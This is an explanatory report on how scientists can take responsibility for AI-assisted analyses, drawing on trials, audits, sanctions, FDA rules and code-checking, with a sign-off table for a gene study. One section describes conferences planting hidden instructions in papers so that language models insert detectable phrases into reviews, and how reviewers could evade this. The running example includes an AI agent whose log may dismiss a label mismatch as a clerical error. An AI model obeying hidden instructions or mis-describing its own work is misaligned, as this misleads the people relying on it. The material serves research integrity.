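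Authors have understandable reasons not to disclose AI use. In *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, Matsubara (2026) points out that journals rarely explain how they will judge a disclosure, so authors may fear that a well-written paper will score lower if they admit to using AI. It's also unclear where grammar checking ends and revising begins. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* also links He and Bu's low figure to stigma.

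### Disclosing is not checking

Even with full disclosure, an editor wouldn't know whether anyone had verified the work. Most of the figures above are also about AI use in writing. He and Bu excluded papers that described using AI in the research itself, so their 0.1% figure doesn't measure how often authors disclose AI data analysis.

Data analysis and statistics made up 11.8% of the reasons authors gave the JAMA Network for using AI, which works out to roughly 270 manuscripts, or 0.3% of all submissions. In 44 submissions to BMJ Group, authors disclosed using AI to collect or analyse data, and in 15 they disclosed using it to write code.

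Journal editors interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* mostly wanted authors to name the tool, describe the task and attest that they took responsibility for the material. The editors often found these basics missing or in the wrong place.

### A ban on AI in peer review

The closest thing to a randomised trial of an AI rule comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers. The organisers applied one of two policies to each reviewer in the main track. One banned large language models. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. For a subset of papers and reviewers, the organisers chose the policy at random.

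Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the policy made almost no difference to the outcome. Reviewers under the ban accepted 27.0% of papers, compared with 26.5% under the permissive policy. Scores and reviewers' confidence were also nearly identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the researchers who oversaw the process rated them very slightly higher.

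The ban seemed to reduce reviewers' use of language models. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used one, compared with 91.5% of those who were allowed to. Part of that difference comes from who was in each group, because ICML never imposed the ban on reviewers who strongly preferred the permissive policy. Among those with permission, 36.5% admitted at least one use that their policy forbade. Reviewers often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what the rules allowed.

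The true rate of rule-breaking may be higher, since a detector classed only 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written. But Kim and colleagues cite research in which detectors often mistook polished human reviews for AI text, and the ban allowed ordinary spelling and grammar checkers.

The trial can't show the effect of holding reviewers responsible, because under both policies they were fully responsible for their reviews and faced discipline for invented content. It compared two levels of permission to use AI. An equivalent trial for the gene table would compare scientists who are allowed to use the agent with scientists who aren't, but we want to know whether those who use it check its work.

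The effect of a ban may also wear off. After the AACR banned reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023, the number of flagged reviews fell, then started rising again. Evanko and Di Natale describe the fall as more than 50%, but the counts they give fell by only about a quarter, from 46 to 34.

### Signing a peer review

Peer review also provides some of the best tests of a signature's effect. For *Effect of Open Peer Review on Quality of Reviews and on Reviewers' Recommendations* (1999), van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues sent 125 papers submitted to the *BMJ* to two reviewers each. They chose one reviewer from each pair at random to be named to the paper's authors and kept the other anonymous. On a five-point scale, the named reviewers' reports averaged 3.09 for quality and the anonymous ones 3.06. The named reviewers took no longer and made similar recommendations. The clearest effect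 was on willingness to review, as 35% of reviewers declined when asked to be named, against 23% of those asked to review anonymously.

In *Open Peer Review*, Walsh, Rooney and colleagues (2000) asked reviewers for the *British Journal of Psychiatry* whether they would sign their reviews, and 76% agreed. They then randomised 408 manuscripts among the willing reviewers to signed or unsigned review. Signed reviews were better, more courteous and slower to complete, and signers were more likely to recommend publication.

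The two trials may not conflict much. The difference in quality was modest even in the second trial, which included only people who had already agreed to sign. The courtesy and the extra recommendations to publish also look like the conformity that Tetlock and colleagues found, since a signed review goes to authors who the reviewer knows favor the paper. A scientist's sign-off might have a similar effect if its main reader is a supervisor hoping for a long list of genes.

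Neither trial counted errors, but Godlee, Gale and Martyn did in 1998. They planted eight weaknesses in a paper and sent it to 420 *BMJ* reviewers, some of whom had to sign their reports. The 221 who replied found two of the weaknesses on average, and signing made no difference. Of these trials, this one is probably the closest to the swapped-label problem, and its result isn't encouraging. Unlike most planted errors, which a careful reader can at least see, the swap in the gene table was invisible to reviewers.

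### Auditors who sign their names

An auditor, like the scientist, approves figures that other people produced. From 2009, the partner in charge of a British company's audit had to sign the report in her own name as well as the firm's. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Audit Partner Signature*, compared audits before and after the change. Afterwards, companies reported fewer abnormal accruals, which are profits not explained by their cash flow or ordinary business and can be a sign of manipulated accounts. Fewer companies narrowly met a profit target, and auditors issued more reports with reservations. Audit fees also rose, possibly because partners did more work or wanted payment for the added risk.

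In 2017, the United States introduced a weaker rule that requires audit firms to name the partner on a form in a public database, but doesn't require the partner to sign the report personally. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) compared companies affected by the rule with several groups that were not, and found little consistent evidence that audits improved or became more expensive.

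The design of the rules may explain the difference. A personal signature commits the partner before the report goes out, while an American firm can file the form naming its partner weeks later. American partners already faced government inspections and a high risk of lawsuits, so being named publicly may have added little, just as the experimenters' instruction may have added little for airline pilots. But the British improvement may not be entirely due to signatures, because the rule arrived during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious. Comparisons between years can't fully separate the effects of the rule and the crisis.

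Both studies also relied on the accounts to estimate audit quality, because nobody knew how many errors the auditors had missed. A company with no unusual accruals can still have a bad audit. The American case is probably the closer parallel for scientists, because authors' names are already public and another statement that they take responsibility makes them hardly more identifiable.

### The honesty pledge that failed to replicate

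If signing works by reminding people to be honest, they should probably sign before they start. Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported evidence for this in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (2012). In two laboratory experiments, people cheated less when they signed a statement of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In a third experiment, with 13,488 car insurance policies, customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom. Government agencies adopted the practice of having people sign first.

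The 2012 finding that signing first makes people more honest did not replicate. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), a team that included all the original authors, ran five similar experiments with 4,559 people and an exact repeat of one of the originals with 1,235. Signing first made no difference. In 2021, outside analysts on the blog Data Colada showed that the 2012 paper's insurance data were fabricated, and *PNAS* retracted it. The paper had five named authors, and nine years passed before anyone exposed the fabrication.

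The failed replications compared signing first with signing last, so they don't show that pledges are useless. Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in a game where players could earn more by evading tax. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The effect depended on the wording, and experts were poor at predicting which oaths would work best.

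Pledges of this kind address lying, but the scientist who approves the gene table believes the labels are right. A pledge could still help if it made her state something she knows is untrue, such as "I compared the labels with the sample sheet," because she might hesitate before signing. She can pledge to "take full responsibility" without stating anything she knows is untrue.

### What a retraction costs, and who pays

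Authors might check more if an error would damage their careers. Retraction, the withdrawal of a published paper, can do that. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found that after a retraction, citations to each of an author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year compared with similar papers by others. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) put the loss at about 10%. A scientist whose earlier work gets 200 citations a year would therefore lose about 14 to 20 of them.

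The loss depends heavily on how the error came to light. In Lu and colleagues' data, it disappeared when authors reported the error themselves. A scientist therefore has good reason to check the labels even after publication, since she may lose little if she finds and reports the swap herself. Self-reporting isn't quite the same as honest error, because an author who was merely careless may still wait for someone else to complain. Azoulay and colleagues compared mistakes with misconduct, and found that eminent scientists suffered more than less distinguished ones only when misconduct was involved.

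Coauthors don't share the loss equally. Jin, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, found that retractions barely affected citations to eminent coauthors' earlier work but substantially reduced citations to that of less eminent coauthors, especially if they had published with someone famous. This need not contradict the finding about eminent scientists and misconduct, because readers who see a retracted paper by a well-known professor and a doctoral student have to guess who was at fault, and they may guess the student. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2025) found that researchers who have had a paper retracted often stop publishing altogether, particularly if they have little experience.

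The people with the most to lose often have little say over the schedule. A senior author could give a student another week to check an AI agent's work, but has less personal reason to do so.

These are average losses after a retraction, but journals retract only about two papers in every thousand, and a swapped label that nobody notices leads to no retraction. In the earlier model of when a check is worth the signer's time, the loss is therefore large but unlikely. The estimates also come mostly from papers written before AI agents existed, and colleagues might judge an agent's mistake more kindly or more harshly.

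Institutions can also remove the incentive to admit mistakes. Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* reports that India's main research funder will soon require applicants to declare any retractions. If its reviewers treat every retraction alike, a scientist who finds a mistake in her own published paper will have a reason not to report it.

### Sanctions in 2025 and 2026

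In March 2026, ICML announced the largest recent penalty with published figures. It had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because an author of each had broken a ban on using AI to review other people's papers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers detected 795 AI-assisted reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had explicitly agreed not to use AI.

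The organisers caught these reviewers by adding an instruction to each paper, invisible to human readers, for language models to include two odd phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer had less than a one in ten billion chance of using the same pair by accident. A person also checked every match, and Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance of any false accusation at 0.0001. But the method missed many cases. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests, but a reviewer could avoid detection by rewriting the AI's text, or by reading the paper herself and asking the AI about parts of it.

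ICML rejected a paper only if the author designated to review on its behalf had broken the ban. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were designated authors who had done so. The rejection also penalised their coauthors, even if they knew nothing about the review. This might lead coauthors to monitor each other, but the penalty was for breaking an agreement, and the organisers did not judge the quality of the reviews. ICML also records the names of people who break its ethics rules and, according to its *Peer-review Ethics*, may share them with other conferences and journals that ask.

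NeurIPS also used hidden instructions in 2026. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) describes a reviewer, Sören Auer, who found the instruction in a paper and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted it. He withdrew the complaint after finding the same instruction in a second paper.

ICLR had strict disclosure rules for its 2026 meeting. It said in a statement that it had been rejecting papers with invented references and would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use. It used detectors only to select papers for closer review, and required a human to find concrete evidence before acting. The statement does not include the number of rejections.

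arXiv suspends authors for one year for posting unchecked AI output, but restrictions can last longer. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that some returning authors will have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three times, before the restriction ends. arXiv usually holds all coauthors jointly responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. For teams of thousands, it would instead ask the collaboration to find and punish the member who posted the paper. Sigurðsson did not say how many suspensions arXiv has issued.

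Careless papers still appear despite the threat. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, listed 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and 10 arXiv papers that contained blanks or notes saying that results were placeholders. One included a note telling the authors to replace its simulated values with real experimental outputs. Shah, who was ICML's scientific integrity chair, stresses that these examples don't show that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive. They also don't show how common such papers are, since he searched for them.

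arXiv has since tried limiting quantity. From October 2026, it allowed each person to submit two papers a month, after receiving a record 40,363 in September, nearly double the figure two years earlier, as The Insider (2026) reports. Only the person who uploads a paper uses up an allowance, so coauthors can take turns. In the first month of the cap, submissions rose to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

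### Has any rule reduced errors in analysis?

None of this research shows that an AI responsibility rule reduced analytical errors. The search covered studies of AI disclosure and compliance, the ICML trial, and sanctions by journals, conferences and arXiv, but not the wider literature on statistical and analytical mistakes in published papers, which may contain a relevant study.

The nearest available measure is the number of invented references, which are much easier to count. Choi (2026), in *ICML disqualifies 497 papers over AI misuse*, cites a Columbia University study of PubMed, a database of medical research. The study found that one paper in 277 cited at least one reference that doesn't exist in early 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The rate rose about tenfold while most journals were adopting AI policies. AI use also grew enormously over that period, so the policies may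 have prevented an even larger rise. Still, checking that a reference exists takes about a minute, and many authors who had accepted responsibility for their papers evidently didn't do it.

Peer reviewers are unlikely to make up for authors who don't check their own work. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews pointed out a flaw that researchers had inserted.

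Journals could test a responsibility rule directly by adopting it at different times, then having the analyses repeated in a random sample of papers from each journal. The people repeating them would need the laboratories' original records, not files that an AI agent had already labelled.

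## How can responsibility be tied to specific checks of an AI-assisted analysis?

A research group can tie responsibility to a check by recording who did it, when, which files they compared and what their signature means. Drug companies in the United States already keep signed records somewhat like this. Two quick checks would probably expose the swapped labels in the gene table: comparing the agent's labels with the sample sheet, and looking at a gene whose response to the drug is already known. Rerunning the agent's code, which some journals already arrange, could easily miss the swap.

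### From authors to contributors

In 1997, Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* that journals replace authors with contributors. Each paper would list what each contributor had done and name guarantors to answer for the whole work. The ICMJE later adopted the recommendation to specify contributions, but it notes that such lists do not settle how much people must contribute, and how well, to count as authors.

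Many journals now use the standard list in NISO's *CRediT, Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (2022), which sorts contributions into 14 roles, such as methodology, software and supervision. The role closest to checking is validation, which means verifying that results and other outputs can be reproduced. A statistician who reran the agent's code and got the same table could honestly claim that role, but a reader might assume that the statistician had also confirmed which mouse each sample came from. The labels fit better under data curation, which covers annotating and cleaning data, but that role goes to whoever prepared the labels and doesn't show that anyone else compared them with the sheet.

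None of the 14 roles in the standard mentions AI. If an agent does the statistics, the scientist who ran it will probably take the credit for formal analysis, just as if she had done them herself. A new role for AI use would show that she used an agent, but an entry for each check would do more to prevent errors.

A more recent article on authorship, quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, makes a proposal close to the 1997 one. According to the article, not every author in a large team can answer for every part of a paper. Authors should still answer for their own contributions, and at least some of them should make sure that questions about any part are investigated, resolved and documented. For the gene paper, that would mean naming a person responsible for each check and a guarantor who makes sure no check has been left out.

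### What a signature means in a drug laboratory

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates electronic records that drug companies and others must keep or submit. Under Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Two people can therefore sign the same record in different roles. The section *Signature manifestations* had the same wording in eCFR, the government's online edition, in June 2026.

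Each signature belongs to one person, and the system must link it to the signed record so that nobody can easily copy the signature onto another record. Companies also need written policies that hold people accountable for what they sign. They must keep an audit trail, which is a computer-generated, time-stamped record of who created, changed or deleted what.

A signature that means "approval" might show only that a scientist approved a gene table at a particular time, not that she opened the sample sheet. Stating a more precise meaning can be difficult. PharmTech's *Signatures* responds to people who were unsure how to state the meaning of signatures on their documents, and explains that the regulations give little detail about this.

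Drug-testing laboratories have a more specific rule. The person who performs a test signs for it, and a second person signs to show that they reviewed the original records for accuracy, completeness and compliance with standards. A colleague who read only the agent's table would not meet that rule, because the table isn't an original record.

In a 2008 rule, the FDA explained that a machine can replace the first of the two people who perform and check certain manufacturing steps, such as weighing ingredients, so one human check is enough. Some companies wanted the same treatment for laboratory records, but the FDA refused. It reasoned that a person usually starts a laboratory test and makes sure that the equipment works properly, so a second person must still review the work. In R&D World's *FDA GMP Update* (2008), the consultant R.D. McDowall gives a reason the FDA did not state, that people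 have to interpret laboratory data.

An AI agent could fit either description. If it counts as the machine that performs a step, only the scientist needs to check that step. If she counts as the first person, because she chose the files and wrote the instructions, someone else should review the original records. The second view suits the gene table better because her instructions may have contributed to the mistake and she has a stake in the result.

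The FDA also rejected a proposal to let advance testing of software replace checks of how it performs in use. Rejecting it seems even more sensible for an agent whose developer keeps updating it. However, the FDA lets companies adjust how much they check to a system's complexity and reliability, and it doesn't normally expect anyone to repeat every calculation by hand.

These legal requirements are not evidence that a second signature catches errors. As the control-room experiments showed, people may check less when they know someone else is checking too.

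### What rerunning the code finds

Some journals have outsiders rerun an analysis before publication. The American Economic Association (AEA) appointed Lars Vilhuber as its first data editor in 2018. His team checks that the code produces the paper's results and that the authors have documented where their data came from. According to the AEA Data Editor, the team now handles about 400 articles a year. Undergraduates do almost all the checks, after about 20 hours of training.

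The team has written 4,470 reports on about 2,791 manuscripts, an average of 1.6 each. These totals don't show how often the team found a wrong result, because something as minor as a missing file can lead to a second report. Vilhuber (2022) warns that an analysis can be "reproducible, but wrong".

In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, Brodeur, Mikola and Cook (2024) and a large team of colleagues re-examined 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals, most of which had a data editor. They could fully reproduce more than 85% of results from the original code and data, but they found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, even after excluding minor problems such as missing software packages. If both percentages describe the same papers, at least a tenth of the papers reproduced fully and still contained a coding error. The papers were not a random sample, so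 neither percentage is a reliable rate for the two fields.

Finding those errors took much longer than rerunning code. About half of the teams spent 5 to 20 days on their reports, and most of the others spent longer. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*.

CODECHECK is a cheaper service for any field. A volunteer or journal staff member follows the authors' instructions, runs their code and asks them to fix whatever doesn't work. The checker then publishes a certificate that describes what they ran and includes the output. Nüst and Eglen (2021), in *CODECHECK*, report 25 such checks, which generally took two to five hours each, excluding computing time. They say the checker confirms that the code produces the stated output but doesn't judge whether the method is right.

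In slides for an April 2026 talk, Eglen and Nüst (2026) require even less of the checker, who confirms that the code produces the expected number of output files but doesn't check their contents, which are available for others to inspect. They also describe the system as very easy to cheat. The speaker had never failed to reproduce a paper, but this is little evidence of how many papers had problems at first, because authors can keep correcting their files until the code runs. Common problems, such as missing instructions and file locations that exist only on the author's computer, would stop the gene analysis from running but wouldn't put two mice in the wrong groups.

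CODECHECK is also still a small service. 4TU.ResearchData, a repository for Dutch technical universities, offers it as a pilot and can't guarantee how long a check will take.

Outside checks give a signer more reason to be careful, but rerunning the analysis does so only for errors that a rerun can reveal. Publishing the files may help more in the long run, because a later reader could compare the labels with the sample sheet if the authors publish that too.

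### A sign-off record for the gene table

The gene paper's five authors could divide the checks as follows. This is an illustration, and nobody has tested this particular record.

| Check | Who signs | What the signature means | Evidence kept | Would it catch the swap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels against the sample sheet | Technician | "I compared all twelve labels in the agent's file with the sheet before I saw any results." | Photograph of the sheet; the agent's label file; twelve tube numbers with any mismatches | Yes, if the sheet is right |
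| Known marker gene | Scientist who ran the agent | "I chose this gene before opening the table and looked at its activity in each sample." | Dated note of the choice; plot with one point per sample | Probably, if the drug strongly affects the gene |
| Rerun from raw data | Statistician | "I ran the saved code on the raw files and compared my table with the agent's." | Raw files, code and software versions; both tables | Only if the rerun doesn't repeat the agent's matching |
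| Review of the record | One senior author, as guarantor | "I opened the evidence for each check, and no mismatch is unresolved." | Dated note of each mismatch and its explanation | Only if the evidence shows it |

The other senior author signs for no check because he did none, although he still answers for the paper as an author.

The technician can do her comparison in about ten minutes. Since she filled in the sheet herself, she may not notice if she wrote down the wrong tube. If she finds a mismatch, she records it even if the agent's log lists it as a clerical error, and it stays unresolved until someone looks at the tubes.

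The marker gene provides evidence that doesn't depend on the sheet's being right. Suppose earlier research has shown that the drug raises a certain gene's activity from about 20 units to about 100. With correct labels, the two groups should average about 100 and 20. With the swap, they average

(5 × 100 + 20) / 6 ≈ 87 and (5 × 20 + 100) / 6 ≈ 33

The treated group still looks clearly different, so a scientist who compared only the averages might sign. If she plots the samples separately, she will see one supposedly treated mouse at 20 and one supposedly untreated mouse at 100. The plot would also show a mix-up that happened before anyone filled in the sheet.

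Measurements vary, and if those from treated and untreated mice overlap, two misplaced points may not stand out. A new drug may also have no known marker. If the mice include both sexes, the scientist could instead use a gene that is active only in females, but that would miss a swap between two mice of the same sex.

Whether the rerun catches the swap depends on where the agent made it. The statistician will get the same wrong table if his rerun reads a file the agent saved with the wrong labels, or if the mistake is in the code that matches the labels. But if the agent changed the labels in a step it didn't save, a rerun that starts from the raw files and the original sheet will produce a different table. It is safest for the technician to finish first, so that the statistician can use her list of labels instead of the agent's.

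A rerun is still worth doing because it would catch a table containing numbers that the saved code never produced, which neither of the other checks is designed to find. But if it takes as long as a typical CODECHECK, it will need at least twelve times as much time as the label comparison, and a laboratory that can do only one of them to find this error should compare the labels.

### Logs and verification statements for AI

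A log of the agent's work could supply some of this evidence automatically. The FDA's audit trail is a useful model because the computer system records changes independently of the person making them. Similarly, the software that runs an AI agent, rather than the agent itself, would have to record which files the agent opened, what code it ran and which labels it changed.

Someone also has to read the agents' logs, so a laboratory would have to decide who reviews them and how often. The FDA's guidance on data integrity covers both questions for audit trails.

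Publishers have introduced weaker versions of both ideas. Elsevier's 2026 policy advises authors to keep prompts and logs, and Springer Nature's AI Use Declaration includes a statement of accountability. CODECHECK and the AEA's data editor have shown that outsiders can rerun code for many papers. None of the studies described so far tested whether a provenance log or a statement naming a specific check helps scientists find errors in an AI's analysis.

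### Paperwork, box-ticking and junior signers

A laboratory that runs forty exploratory analyses a week can't complete this record for each one. It could reserve the record for results that will go into a paper and choose the checks to suit the analysis. *Improving research quality*, a paper by university research leads in the UK Reproducibility Network, warns that requiring every kind of research to be transparent in the same way could become a box-ticking exercise.

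Outside checks are harder to fund. The AEA's service depends on paid students, and its data editor expects budget cuts. A smaller journal may have to rely on volunteers or on checks inside the laboratory.

People can tick boxes without checking anything, even on a well-designed form, so the form should ask for something they can get only by checking. For example, it could ask the technician to copy all twelve tube numbers from the sheet. She should have to do this whether or not the labels match, because workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment flagged fewer wrong figures when flagging one meant extra typing.

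A laboratory could also test its checkers. With everyone's agreement, a colleague could occasionally swap two labels in a spare copy of the agent's file, then tell the technician whether she caught the swap. This would give her the kind of individual feedback that kept people checking in the control-room experiments. The laboratory would have to keep the altered copy out of the real analysis.

The record could also make it easier for a supervisor to have a doctoral student sign for everything, leaving the student with the blame but little control. The AEA's undergraduates show that junior people can do useful checks, but they check other people's papers for an editor, before final acceptance. Nüst and Eglen also want early-career researchers to do CODECHECKs, while acknowledging that anonymity can protect junior scientists. A student who finds a swapped label in her own supervisor's paper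 is neither working for an editor nor anonymous.

The FDA requires anyone who verifies an automated manufacturing step to have the necessary training and experience. A laboratory could require the same of signers, and also give them enough time and access to the original records. The form should let a student write "not checked" or "mismatch found", and either answer should delay submission until the guarantor has dealt with it. The guarantor should also sign a statement that the student had the time she asked for, since a senior author usually controls the schedule.
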